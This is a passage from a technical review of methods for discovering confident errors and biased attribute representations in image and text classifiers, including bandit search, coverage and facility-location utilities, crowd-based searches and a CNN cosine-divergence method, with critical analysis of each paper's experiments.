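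These experiments are a favourable test. Removing whole groups from the training data makes errors likely to clump, so three of the datasets provide little evidence that errors clump when nobody has planted them. The Amazon reviews are more informative because their errors came from a real difference between electronics and books.

Decision trees may also be unusually easy to search. A tree gives the same confidence to all inputs that reach the same leaf, and each leaf is defined by a combination of feature values, as are the patterns in the partitioning step. The groups could therefore closely match the tree's leaves. The tests on other models only partly address this, since each covers a single dataset.

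A developer also can't tell from regret how many errors to expect from a given number of queries. Other researchers couldn't simply rerun the experiments to find out, because Lakkaraju and colleagues did not release their code or datasets, and Bansal and Weld had to recreate both.

### Why looking for uncertain or unusual inputs isn't enough

Active learning also uses a limited number of labels on selected inputs, but its purpose is to train the model. The developer labels the inputs that should improve the model most, retrains it, and repeats. Many active learning methods choose the inputs on which the model is least certain, so they find known unknowns. Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on such methods to find unknown unknowns, because the model's own scores don't reveal these errors.

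Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call active learning a well-known strategy for detecting unknown unknowns. This partly conflicts with their own description of existing methods, which they say mainly select inputs on the decision boundary, where the model is unsure, or inputs that fit the model poorly. Boundary inputs are not confident errors, though poorly fitting inputs might be, depending on how a method measures fit. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that active learning may be inefficient unless the initial training set has at least one example of every kind of input. A training set without white dogs doesn't meet this condition.

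Outlier detection looks for inputs that differ from most of the data, so it may miss white dogs even when all the dogs in training were black. A white dog may look quite similar to the white cats in the training set, which could be why the model labels it "cat" with such confidence.

Lakkaraju and colleagues compared their full method with simple versions of both ideas. One baseline queried the lowest-confidence inputs in the search space. Two others queried the inputs furthest from the training data, measured by either the average distance to all training inputs or the distance to the nearest one. A fourth chose inputs at random. The full method had the lowest regret on all four datasets, even though the two distance baselines used the training data, which the full method could not access.

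The low-confidence baseline was at a disadvantage because the search space contained only predictions with confidence above 0.65. The comparison is still fair for this purpose, since every method searched the same predictions. But because of the disadvantage, the result is not evidence against active learning as a way to train models.

### Whether the method examined CNNs

Later work on CNNs often describes this method as a way to examine their internal features. In their survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, Zhang and Zhu (2018) say that the method grouped all the points in a CNN's feature space into "thousands of pseudo-categories". On their account, it assumed that a good CNN would reserve each pseudo-category's region for part of one object class. It then showed people random samples from each region and treated a mixture of classes as a sign of a flaw.

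The paper's method groups only the inputs that the model confidently assigned to the critical class, and it doesn't use the model's internal features. After the first round, it concentrates its queries on groups that have produced errors or that it has rarely tried. It doesn't show people random samples from every group to check whether the group is pure.

Lakkaraju and colleagues also did not test it on a CNN. They classified the photographs with decision trees and logistic regression, using the super-pixel features. The appendix includes one neural network, a multilayer perceptron with five hidden layers, none of them convolutional, which classified Amazon reviews.

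*Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (2018), *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (2018) and *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019) also repeat the claim in a shorter form, crediting the method with finding blind spots in the knowledge of a pre-trained CNN. A reader could easily conclude from this that someone had already shown the method to work on a CNN.

A developer could apply the method to a CNN, since it needs only the model's labels and confidence scores, but choosing the features for the groups would be difficult. Super-pixels record which patches appear in an image, and a CNN's errors might depend on something else, such as pose or lighting. The CNN's embedding would probably be a better guide to which images it treats alike, but using it would mean giving up the black-box setting. The patterns also need features with a limited set of values, and an embedding consists of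 continuous numbers. The developer would have to divide each number's values into ranges, or replace the partitioning step with ordinary clustering and lose the descriptions of the groups.

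## Deciding which confident errors are worth finding, 2018 to 2022

Lakkaraju and colleagues rewarded every confident error on a photograph equally. Bansal and Weld also object that ten near-identical errors, such as those on photographs of white chihuahuas in the same pose, earn the same reward as ten that show how far the blind spot extends, and that an error on a very rare kind of image earns as much as an error on a common one.

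The bandit algorithm adds to the repetition by returning to the group with the most errors. When Bansal and Weld searched photographs of cats and dogs, the first five errors found by even an ideal bandit policy looked very similar, and most showed striped tabby cats near a cage.

### Rewarding coverage

Bansal and Weld's alternative starts from the idea that an error also tells the developer something about similar inputs. Let $T$ be the search space and $S$ the set of errors found so far. The coverage utility is

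$$U(S) = \sum_{x \in T} c_x \cdot \max_{q \in S} \text{sim}(x, q)$$

where $c_x$ is the model's confidence on input $x$, and $\text{sim}(x,q)$ is the similarity between $x$ and a discovered error $q$, from 0 to 1. Each input counts only its most similar error. If the search has found no errors, the utility is 0.

Suppose the search space contains two white chihuahuas and two white poodles, all labelled "cat" with 0.9 confidence. The similarity is 0.9 between dogs of the same breed and 0.1 between dogs of different breeds, and each photograph has a similarity of 1 with itself. If the search finds both chihuahuas, the utility is

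$$0.9 \times (1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 1.98$$

and if it finds one dog of each breed, the utility is

$$0.9 \times (1 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.9) = 3.42$$

Leaving out query costs, the older utility is 2 in both cases.

The same numbers show diminishing returns. The first chihuahua adds 1.89. After that, the second chihuahua adds only 0.09, while a poodle adds 1.53. The coverage utility is submodular, meaning that an error never adds more to a set of discoveries than it would to a part of that set. It also favours common kinds of error, because an error in a crowded region has more neighbours to cover.

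One weakness of the utility is that an error covers its neighbours even if the model classified them correctly. For example, a misclassified white dog that looks like a white cat also counts as covering all the white cats around it. Finding those correct predictions adds nothing to the utility, although Bansal and Weld acknowledge that they could help a developer see where a blind spot ends.

### Searching without knowing where the errors are

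Finding the set of queries with the highest coverage utility is intractable, even for someone who knows every error. A greedy algorithm with that knowledge can get reasonably close by repeatedly adding the error that increases utility most. A standard result guarantees it at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value for functions that never decrease as items are added and have diminishing returns.

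A real search has no such guarantee. Picking the input with the largest gain requires knowing which inputs are errors, since a correct prediction adds nothing. Finding that out uses up queries. In the worst case, every query returns a correct prediction and the utility stays at 0.

Bansal and Weld's search therefore estimates the probability that each input is an error and multiplies it by the coverage that the error would add. It groups the inputs into clusters and updates the estimate for a cluster after each query there. If $n$ queries in the cluster have found $e$ errors, the new estimate is

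$$\phi = \frac{\lambda \phi_0 + e}{\lambda + n}$$

where $\phi_0$ is the starting estimate and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it counts. With $\phi_0 = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 2$, for example, two errors in three queries raise the estimate to 0.44. The better of their two versions, Greedy-conf, bases the starting estimates on the model's confidence. The other gives every input the same starting estimate.

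They tested the search on their rebuilt versions of Lakkaraju and colleagues' four datasets. For the photographs, they asked crowd workers to rate how black each animal was and removed the black cats from the training set. The critical class was "dog", so the planted errors were black cats that the model classified as dogs. The classifier was a small CNN with two convolutional layers. They also ran the bandit algorithm on this classifier, using k-means clusters instead of Lakkaraju and colleagues' partitioning step.

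| Dataset | Greedy-conf's gain in coverage utility over the bandit | Share of the all-knowing greedy algorithm's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective and objective sentences | 24.1% | 63.1% |
| Movie review sentences | 42.7% | 58.8% |
| Amazon reviews | 41.9% | 73.5% |
| Cat and dog photographs (CNN) | 46.4% | 48.3% |

The abstract reports that the method came "within 60.9%" of an upper bound, meaning that Greedy-conf achieved on average 60.9% of the coverage utility of a greedy algorithm given every error in advance, not that it fell 60.9% short. The average is taken over the four percentages in the last column, and the one for the CNN is below 50%. These percentages compare utility, not the number of errors found. They also aren't percentages of the best possible utility, because the fully informed algorithm is only guaranteed to reach about 63% of that.

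The gains over the bandit are unsurprising, because Bansal and Weld scored both methods by a utility that the bandit was not designed to maximise. They measured similarity between photographs by comparing raw pixels, so two photographs could count as similar because of their backgrounds. A more varied set of errors is not always more useful. The training set lacked black cats, yet the bandit found tabbies near a cage, which may be a blind spot that nobody planted. A developer can recognise that pattern because the five photographs are so alike, whereas five very different errors might have no visible theme.

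Retraining can test variety without relying on the coverage utility. In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) trained a classifier on photographs of birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on photographs that also included aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks. They compared the coverage search with their own method, which selects images that the model and people group differently. For each image, the method ranks the most similar photographs twice, once by the network's embedding and once by the nouns in captions from five people. It then picks the images whose two rankings disagree most.

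Their method found more errors than the coverage search. But the coverage search's images improved the classifier more when added to the training set, up to about 500 images. Han and colleagues attribute this to a better spread across the three missing classes. So variety can matter more than the number of errors when a developer wants to repair a model with few new labels.

Han and colleagues' method is less practical than the comparison suggests because it needs a caption for every test image. The captions usually name the object, and Han and colleagues took their training labels from them, so a developer who had the captions could compare them directly with the model's predictions. In the first round, 55 of the 100 images selected came from the missing classes, but those classes made up about half of the test set.

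Within the first three rounds, retraining also significantly lowered the classifier's confidence in its remaining wrong answers on the missing classes. This turned some unknown unknowns into known unknowns, which an ordinary search of low-confidence predictions could find.

### Errors that a calibrated model should make

In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette (2018) question whether many confident errors are worth finding. Earlier searches counted any error above 0.65 confidence as an unknown unknown. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 35% of its predictions at 0.65 confidence, so 100 queries at that level should find about 35 errors. Those errors may show only that the confidence scores are accurate. Maurer and Bennette argue that a search should look for errors that occur more often than the model's confidence implies.

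This is a good objection to counting errors, but the errors can still be informative. A calibrated model can have a blind spot, as in the earlier example of 10,000 test images. If 100 photographs labelled "cat" with 0.65 confidence included 35 white dogs, it would be very useful to know that.

Their other criticism is that the coverage search does badly even by its own measure. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs from each of the four datasets and allowed 100 queries per sample. On all four, querying the least confident predictions above the threshold typically achieved more coverage utility than the coverage search.

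Maurer and Bennette trace this to the formula, where $c_x$ is the confidence of the input being covered rather than that of the error covering it. An error at 0.66 confidence can therefore receive a high reward if its neighbours have high confidence. Low-confidence errors are also easier to find, and the least-confident search did find more of them.

This conflicts with Bansal and Weld's report that Greedy-conf beat the same simple strategy on all four datasets. Maurer and Bennette sampled repeatedly, so a lucky starting point probably doesn't explain their result. However, they searched smaller sets of inputs and trained a larger CNN, with eight convolutional layers instead of two. At the least, the advantage of the coverage search seems to depend on the setup.

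### Rewarding overconfidence

Maurer and Bennette base their replacement on the facility location problem, in which a company chooses sites that are profitable and close to its customers. A discovered error plays the part of a site, and the inputs are the customers:

$$W(S) = \sum_{q \in S} \log\frac{1}{1-c_q} \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in T} \min_{q \in S} d(x,q)$$

Here $c_q$ is the model's confidence in the error $q$, $d$ is the distance between two inputs, and $n$ is the number of inputs in the search. The sum on the left rewards errors made with high confidence. The average on the right is a penalty that shrinks as the discovered errors spread out and leave fewer inputs far from all of them.

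The reward for finding an error depends on how many queries it would take to find one if the model were calibrated. At 0.9 confidence, one prediction in ten should be wrong, so finding an error should take about 10 queries. At 0.99, it should take 100. Maurer and Bennette use the logarithm of this number so that the search doesn't use up its queries on extremely rare errors.

The logarithm has a side effect, which shows up if one works out the average reward per query for a perfectly calibrated model:

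| Confidence | Expected queries per error | Reward for an error | Average reward per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2.9 | 1.05 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.61 | 0.05 |

In the last column, querying predictions near the threshold yields the most utility even though the model isn't overconfident anywhere. If the utility rewarded only overconfidence, that column would be the same at every confidence. The utility therefore retains some of the preference for uncertain predictions that Maurer and Bennette criticise in the coverage utility.

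Their algorithm chooses a query by estimating each input's chance of being an error and calculating the expected utility. It estimates that chance with a logistic regression on the model's confidence and the input's features, refitted as labels arrive. This lets it learn that white dogs are more likely to be errors than cats at the same confidence. Bansal and Weld's clusters can capture similar differences, but a regression can also use each label to improve its estimates across the whole search space.

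The least-confident search scored better on the new utility for the two sets of sentences, and Maurer and Bennette's search typically scored better for the Amazon reviews and the photographs. They attribute the result on the sentences to the classifiers being most overconfident just above the threshold, where the least-confident search begins. The side effect of the logarithm may also have contributed. They write in a caption that their search did better in all four cases, which contradicts their text.

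For a comparison that didn't depend on any method's own utility, they used the standardised discovery ratio:

$$\text{SDR} = \frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum_{q \in Q}(1 - c_q)}$$

where $Q$ is the set of queried inputs. The denominator is the number of errors that a calibrated model would make on them. If a search makes 100 queries at 0.9 confidence and finds 25 errors, the ratio is 2.5, because only 10 were expected. In the example of the 35 white dogs, a search that queried only the dogs would have a ratio of about 2.9, even though the model is calibrated on the 100 photographs as a whole.

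All four search methods had similar ratios on the two sets of sentences. Maurer and Bennette's search did moderately better on the one CNN, which classified cats and dogs. Its median ratio there was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of both the bandit and the least-confident search. A high ratio doesn't mean that the errors have anything in common. If a network is overconfident on every kind of image, the ratio will be high whichever images the search selects, and temperature scaling may be enough to correct the overconfidence.

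### Asking people to contradict a rule

All of these searches choose from a fixed set of inputs, whereas workers in Beat the Machine could look anywhere but had little guidance. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) combined the two approaches.

The method first generates a set of short decision rules that approximate when the model confidently predicts the critical class. For a classifier of film reviews, a rule might be that a review containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. A worker then receives a review that fits the rule. If the review is already negative, the worker reports an error. Otherwise, the worker tries to edit it so that it becomes negative but still fits the rule, for example by writing that the best part was the closing credits. A worker who can't do this rejects the task. A bandit algorithm chooses which rule to use next, based on how often each has led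 to errors.

Vandenhof and Law tested their method on film reviews, food reviews and text messages, after removing one cluster of examples from the training data. It earned 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% more utility on the three datasets than Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, with utility measured as one unit per error minus the cost of the worker's action. Both the existing texts and the workers' edits produced substantial numbers of errors.

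The rules mattered more than the algorithm that selected them, since choosing a rule at random worked about as well. Workers who saw no rule did much worse on two of the datasets. On the film reviews, the rules described the model poorly, with a precision of only 60.7%, which is probably why they made little difference there.

Vandenhof and Law did not test the method on images, where it would be hard to apply. Changing a few words takes seconds, but turning a photograph of a black dog into a convincing photograph of a white one takes much more work. Han and colleagues make the same objection and add that searching the web for suitable images is also difficult.

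### A public search for misclassified photographs

Google's CATS4ML challenge made the task easier by giving people an existing collection to search, the Open Images Dataset. Aroyo and Paritosh invited researchers and developers to find unmanipulated photographs in it that image classifiers would get wrong. Participants submitted pairs of an image and a label, such as a photograph of a bat with the label "bird". They earned points for a pair if human raters disagreed with the average score of several models.

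Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, analysed the results. Ten participants submitted 10,668 different valid pairs, covering 23 labels. The researchers collected 19 human judgements on whether each label applied, and 14 more on the pairs where people disagreed with one another or with a model. They called a pair clear if at least 66% of the judgements agreed.

By that standard, 38.5% of the pairs were ambiguous. Raters disagreed about whether a painting of a bird, a sports mascot or a roast chicken counted as a bird. The wording of the question also affected their verdicts. Raters judged whether a label applied in one task and whether a model's answer was correct in the other. The verdict changed on 35.8% of the pairs that went through both tasks, almost always to or from "ambiguous".

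This is a problem for every search that relies on an oracle. Lakkaraju and colleagues' utility, the coverage utility and the discovery ratio all count a disagreement with the oracle as a model error. If the search finds unusual images, as it is meant to, some of the disagreements will be about what the label means. CATS4ML participants were looking for difficult cases, so 38.5% is probably much higher than the rate in an ordinary dataset, but one person's label is weak evidence on difficult images.

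The 6,564 clear pairs are better evidence of failures. Of these, 72.8% were misclassified by at least one of six models, and 710 were misclassified by all six, so a majority vote would not have corrected them. The models, developed between 2015 and 2022, were variants of the same CNN design, so their shared errors are not surprising.

Parrish and colleagues also asked raters why the models had failed, and let them give more than one reason. Raters cited visual similarity for 55% of the 710 pairs, an unusual depiction of the object for 33% and a misleading background for 30%. These reasons are guesses from looking at the images, since nobody altered a background to see whether the prediction changed. The counts include wrong answers at any level of model confidence, so not all of the errors are unknown unknowns.

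### Comparing what a network uses with what it should use

Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *What Should You Know?*, used people's explanations during the search to help find further errors, instead of collecting them only afterwards. They tested their method, Scalpel-HS, on networks that recognise indoor scenes. In one example, a network classified a kitchen as a conference room. It had relied on a chair and the ceiling, whereas a person would have looked at the oven, microwave, counter and sink.

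The method begins by dividing the images into groups and selecting a representative image from each. It groups them by their appearance and by the objects and relationships that other software has detected in them, such as an oven next to a counter. Crowd workers then do two tasks on the representative images:

- **What the network should know.** Workers correct the list of detected objects and relationships, rate how relevant each is to the scene, and choose the smallest set that would be enough to identify it.
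- **What the network really knows.** Workers look at a heat map of the pixels that most affected the prediction. They name the highlighted objects and rate how relevant they are.

Comparing the answers gives a short description of the failure, for example that the network mistakes kitchens for conference rooms when it misses the oven. The method then treats other confident predictions in the same group as probable errors of the same kind, so one annotated image can expose several errors without further labels.

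To test this, Sharifi Noorian and colleagues planted biases in two CNNs, a ResNet and a DenseNet. They removed beds from the training images of every scene except bedrooms, so that the networks would associate beds too strongly with bedrooms. They also removed ovens from the training kitchens, so that the networks would not learn to use them. Workers annotated 300 images from each of two test collections.

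Sharifi Noorian and colleagues scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that were errors) and recall (the share of errors that the method flagged). Scalpel-HS's average F1 was 31% higher than the bandit method's. The gain ranged from about 3% to 64% across the eight combinations of network, test collection and type of error. They claim that Scalpel-HS did best on every measure, but their figures include exceptions. In one combination, the bandit found 63% of the errors and Scalpel-HS found 53%.

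The comparison also gives both methods the same number of images, but not the same amount of human work. Workers' pay suggests they spent about seven minutes on each Scalpel-HS assignment, while the bandit only requires someone to name the scene. Removing both human tasks lowered precision by 26% and recall by 10%. Asking workers what the network should know accounted for only 5% of each, so most of the benefit came from the heat maps.

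The descriptions are harder to evaluate than the error counts, because usually nobody knows the real reason for a prediction. The planted biases provide a partial check. On the ResNet, Scalpel-HS identified all nine planted concepts in one test collection and eight in the other, where the missed concept had caused only 13 errors. It was much worse at finding all the images that each concept affected. With 300 annotated images, it found about 60% of the errors from planted biases in one collection and 42% in the other.

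## Comparing attribute representations inside a CNN, 2017 to 2018

Zhang and colleagues tested their CNN's lipstick score on two faces. They masked the mouth and also pasted in a different one, but neither edit changed the score much. Heat maps showed that the score depended on unrelated parts of the face.

This check requires someone to suspect the lipstick score and then edit photographs. Scalpel-HS later relied on crowd workers to inspect heat maps one image at a time. Zhang and colleagues wanted to check every attribute at once, so they compared the attributes with one another. A smile shows mainly around the mouth, away from the hair, so a network that had learned both smiling and black hair properly would use different activations for each. If both scores depend on the same activations, such as those around the eyes, at least one of the representations is probably biased.

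The method requires access to the network's internals, its labelled training images, and rules about how the attributes relate. It does not need test images or an oracle.

### Turning a score into weights

The method first works out how strongly an attribute's score depends on each activation in a feature map. A fixed image makes this simple, because it determines which values the network sets to zero between layers. After that, the later layers only multiply by constants and add, so the score is a weighted sum:

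$$Y_i = \nu_i^\top x + \beta_i$$

Here $x$ lists the activations in the feature map, $Y_i$ is the score for attribute $i$, $\nu_i$ lists the weights and $\beta_i$ is a constant. The weights are the gradient of the score, or how much it would rise with a small increase in each activation. Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, gives them directly. The weights differ from image to image.

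Many of the activations in a feature map have little effect on any one attribute. The method therefore keeps a small number of them with a mask $\rho_i$, a list of zeros and ones that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left((\rho_i \circ \nu_i)^\top x + \beta_i - Y_i\right)^2\right] + \lambda \|\rho_i\|_1$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The squared term is the error that comes from dropping activations, averaged over the training images, and the other term charges $\lambda$ for every activation kept. A greedy search finds an approximate solution. The activations that remain are the attribute's inference pattern.

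The weights vary from image to image but the mask doesn't, so each attribute has a fixed set of positions. This suits cropped faces, where the mouth is always in roughly the same place, better than scenes, where a tree can be anywhere.

### Comparing two attributes

Let $v_i = \rho_i \circ \nu_i$ be the weights that remain after masking. For each image, the method compares two attributes by the cosine of the angle between their weights:

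$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \frac{v_i^\top v_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

The cosine is 1 if the two attributes use the same activations in the same proportions, $-1$ if they use them in exactly opposite ways, and 0 if they have no activations in common. Take two small networks with four activations each:

| | Hair | Eyebrows | Cheeks | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, black hair | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network A, smiling | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
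| Network B, black hair | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Network B, smiling | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In network A the products of the matching entries are all 0, so the cosine is 0. In network B the eyebrows contribute $2 \times 2 = 4$, and each list has length $\sqrt{5}$, so the cosine is $4/5 = 0.8$. Network B depends heavily on the eyebrows for both attributes and does not use the mouth to estimate smiling.

One photograph could be unusual, so the method collects the cosines over the training images that have at least one of the two attributes. Zhang and colleagues found that the CNN represented an attribute mainly by what images with that attribute had in common.

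### Checking the cosines against human rules

People then label the attribute pairs that they feel sure about, for example as "not related" or "probably positive". They don't have to say what the cosine should be. For each label, the method takes the cosines of all the pairs with that label and fits a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve, to their mean and variance. This curve, $P$, is the standard for every pair in the group. The method measures how far a pair's own distribution of cosines, $Q$, departs from it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

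$$\text{KL}(P\|Q) = \int_{-1}^{1} P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}\, dc$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions match. Suppose the cosines of unrelated pairs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the cosines for smiling and black hair have the same standard deviation but a mean of 0.3, the divergence is about 1.1. An attribute's overall score is its average divergence across all its labelled pairs, and a high score suggests that the network hasn't learned the attribute well.

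A pair can also get a high divergence when nothing is wrong, because the attribute scores don't distinguish a narrow distribution from a shifted one. If both curves were Gaussian and the cosines for smiling and black hair had a mean of exactly 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence would still be 0.81. This could happen often, because the fitted curve pools many pairs and will usually be wider than the distribution for a single pair.

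The standard also comes from the network being examined. Zhang and colleagues assume that the network has learned most pairs well, so that biased pairs stand out as outliers. If it had the same fault in most pairs with a given label, that fault would become the standard. For example, suppose people label 20 pairs as positively related, but the network has learned no connection in any of them. All 20 cosines are near 0, so the fitted mean is also near 0 and the method finds nothing unusual.

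Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, give some reason to doubt the assumption for faces. They trained a deeper CNN, VGG16, to recognise blond hair in the same collection of celebrity photographs that Zhang and colleagues used. For each of the 40 attributes in the collection, they found the direction in the last convolutional layer that best matched its labels. The cosines between these directions formed two large blocks, one for attributes associated with women and one for those associated with men, so overlap between attributes was common in that network. The comparison is indirect because they derived the directions from correlations between activations and labels, and a network can contain such a correlation without using it for its output.

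### Missing relationships and failure modes

A high divergence can mean two things. In both cases, the method requires a pair's average cosine, $m$, to differ from the average for its label, $\mu$, by more than 0.2.

If $m$ lies between $-0.2$ and 0.2, the network uses few of the same activations for the two attributes, and the pair is a missing relationship. For example, people might label heavy make-up and attractiveness as positively related. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $m = 0.1$, the relationship would be missing.

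If $m$ is above 0.2 or below -0.2, the method derives a failure mode, which is a combination of attribute values on which it predicts the CNN will fail. In network B, smiling and black hair have a cosine of 0.8, whereas unrelated pairs should average about 0. The network's scores for the two attributes rise and fall together, so it will tend to make mistakes on people with only one of the attributes. Of the two possible combinations, the method picks the one with fewer training images. If the training set had 6,000 people with black hair who weren't smiling and 9,000 smiling people with other hair colours, the failure mode would be black hair without a smile. When the network has wrongly learned a negative relationship, the candidates are images with both attributes and images with neither.

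Choosing only one combination can miss a real failure. In the white dog example, the network has learned a positive relationship between being a dog and having black fur. The candidate combinations are dogs without black fur and black animals that aren't dogs. The training set has neither, so their counts are tied at zero, and the network is likely to fail on both.

The thresholds are also looser than the reasoning behind them justifies. A pair that people labelled as positive, with $\mu = 0.5$ and $m = 0.8$, meets the conditions for a failure mode even though the network also represents the relationship as positive.

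### The networks and the cost of the rules

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on AlexNet, a CNN from 2012 with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. They trained one network on CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities and 40 yes-or-no attributes. They cropped each photograph to the face before training. They trained another network on the SUN Attribute database, which has 14,000 photographs of scenes. Most of SUN's 102 attributes appear in very few images, so the team kept the 24 with the most even split between present and absent.

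For CelebA they labelled 597 of the 780 possible pairs: 549 as not related, 21 as probably negative, 18 as probably positive and 9 as definitely negative, such as black and blond hair. For SUN they labelled 146 of the 276 pairs using only two labels, positive (83) and negative (63).

This takes little work compared with producing the 8 million attribute labels in CelebA, but the network needed those labels to learn the attributes. The method saves effort when a developer already has a network with many attribute outputs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of attributes. A network with 1,000 outputs has 499,500 pairs, so people could label only a small fraction of them.

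The labels are also very uneven. If unrelated pairs have a typical cosine of 0, they can produce failure modes but never missing relationships, because $m$ can't be both within 0.2 of zero and more than 0.2 from zero. All the missing relationships on CelebA would then have to come from the other 48 pairs. The standard for "definitely negative" is based on only nine pairs, so one badly learned pair could shift it noticeably.

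### Low error rates with biased representations

On CelebA, the attributes with the highest divergence were "attractive", "wearing lipstick", "heavy makeup" and "double chin". The network's error rates were 8.1% for lipstick and 4.5% for double chin, both below its average of 11.1%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low error rate doesn't guarantee a good representation.

The result for lipstick supports this better than the one for double chin. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) examined 10,136 CelebA images in which each face appearance occurred twice. CelebA's labels gave 6.8% of these images a double chin and 48% lipstick. A network that always answered "no double chin" would therefore have an error rate of only 6.8% on those images. This makes an error rate of 4.5% weak evidence that the network learned the attribute, and the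 high divergence for double chin may just mean that it learned it poorly. Always answering "no lipstick" would give an error rate of about 48%, so 8.1% is much stronger evidence of learning, and the test with the masked mouth suggests that the network detected lipstick largely without looking at the lips.

All these error rates measure disagreement with CelebA's labels. *MAAD-Face* (2020) estimates that those labels are only 85% accurate, so a network can lower its measured error by learning the labellers' mistakes.

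### Training on deliberately biased data

To see how bias in the data affects the divergence, Zhang and colleagues chose 10 random pairs of attributes from each dataset and planted a bias for each pair by deleting a share $\tau$ of the training images that had one attribute without the other. With $\tau = 1$, they deleted all of those images, so the two attributes were always both present or both absent. They used four values of $\tau$ for CelebA and three for SUN, and trained a new CNN on each of the 70 resulting datasets.

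The divergence was high when $\tau$ was 1 and usually fell, though not proportionally, as the images were put back. It also differed greatly between attribute pairs. A small bias linking heavy make-up with pointy noses produced a very large divergence, while a small bias linking "male" with oval faces had little effect. The paper suggests that the CNN could easily extract the correct patterns for "male" and "oval face".

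That explanation is doubtful for oval faces. Wu and colleagues had two people label the same 1,000 cropped faces. The two disagreed about oval faces on 466 and about pointy noses on 490, close to what random answers would give. If people can't agree which faces are oval, it isn't clear that correct patterns exist. The difference between the pairs may have more to do with the other attribute in each. The labellers disagreed about "male" on only 23 faces but about heavy make-up on 181.

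The experiment shows that the divergence responds to planted bias, but it is weaker evidence about how much bias a given dataset will cause. Deleting images also makes the training set smaller, which could raise the divergence by itself. Each setting had only one network, so some of the differences between pairs may come from chance variation in training. Zhang and colleagues also had no independent measure of how biased each representation was, such as a masking test on every network. The claim that bias in the data and bias in the representation are not proportional therefore depends on accepting the divergence as a measure of bias in the representation.

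Developers may not be able to detect a network's bias by counting labels alone. Suppose 90% of the people with attribute 2 also have attribute 1, while people without attribute 2 are evenly split. With these same label counts, the network will probably pick up features of attribute 1 if it represents attribute 2 by what people with it share, but probably not if it represents attribute 2 by what people without it share.

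### Predicting where the network fails

Zhang and colleagues could test the failure modes more directly, by checking the predictions on test images. They ranked the failure modes by divergence and compared the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on ordinary images. For lipstick without heavy make-up, the ordinary accuracy is the average of the lipstick output's accuracy on everyone with lipstick and the make-up output's accuracy on everyone without heavy make-up. The failure-mode accuracy is the average of the same two outputs' accuracies on people with lipstick but no heavy make-up.

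They compared their method with a baseline that used only label counts. For each pair of attributes, the baseline picked the combination of values with the fewest training images, and it ranked the pairs by the entropy of their label combinations.

| Failure modes | Their method: ordinary images → failure modes | Label counts: ordinary images → failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, top 5 | 73.81% → 40.22% | 74.10% → 60.37% |
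| CelebA, top 10 | 72.29% → 46.43% | 69.22% → 58.85% |
| CelebA, top 25 | 67.06% → 49.23% | 68.24% → 59.79% |
| SUN, top 40 | 68.65% → 38.98% | 63.36% → 35.89% |
| SUN, top 50 | 65.73% → 38.86% | 59.29% → 35.62% |

On CelebA's top five failure modes, accuracy fell by 33.6 points, compared with 13.7 points for label counts. An accuracy of 40% on a yes-or-no attribute is worse than chance, as expected if the network were predicting one attribute from the features of another.

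The advantage on SUN was much smaller, at 2 to 3 points. The label-count method found combinations on which the network was less accurate, 35.89% against 38.98% for the top 40. Its accuracy drop was smaller only because the ordinary images in its comparison were harder too. Forty failure modes is a large share of SUN's 146 labelled pairs, so any two methods would probably overlap considerably. The fixed positions in the masks may also have made the mask-based method less effective on scenes.

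The label-count method may have been a weak baseline on CelebA. Zhang and colleagues selected the attribute pairs with the highest entropy, leaving out images with neither attribute. Three equally common combinations have an entropy of 1.58 bits, while a split of 90%, 9% and 1% has an entropy of 0.52 bits. Ranking pairs from highest entropy down would therefore favour those whose rarest combination isn't very rare, which should give a network the least trouble. Ranking combinations by how few training images they had would have been a stronger baseline. Zhang and colleagues' own method also uses label counts, to choose between the two candidate combinations, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the cosines add.

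### Which relationships people should expect

The network trained on CelebA had five missing relationships. It had learned no positive relationship between "attractive" and earrings, neckties or necklaces, and no negative relationship between "chubby" and "oval face" or between a fringe and a hat.

Most of these are hard to see as flaws. People can call two attributes related because they often occur together, or because both appear in the same part of the image. The cosine measures only whether the network uses the same activations for both. The rule about smiling and black hair counts shared activations as a fault, but the rule about attractiveness and neckties requires them. A network that judged attractiveness by neckties would be using a spurious feature, even though attractive celebrities may well wear more neckties.

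Some attribute labels are also unreliable. Wu and colleagues' two labellers disagreed about attractiveness on 377 of the 1,000 faces. Jewellery and neckties often fall outside a cropped face. Of the faces labelled in CelebA as having a necklace, 55.8% showed none after cropping, compared with 30% for neckties and 17% for earrings. Zhang and colleagues also cropped their images, though perhaps not in the same way. A network can't learn what a necklace looks like from photographs that don't show one, so the missing relationship between necklaces and "attractive" is hard to interpret.

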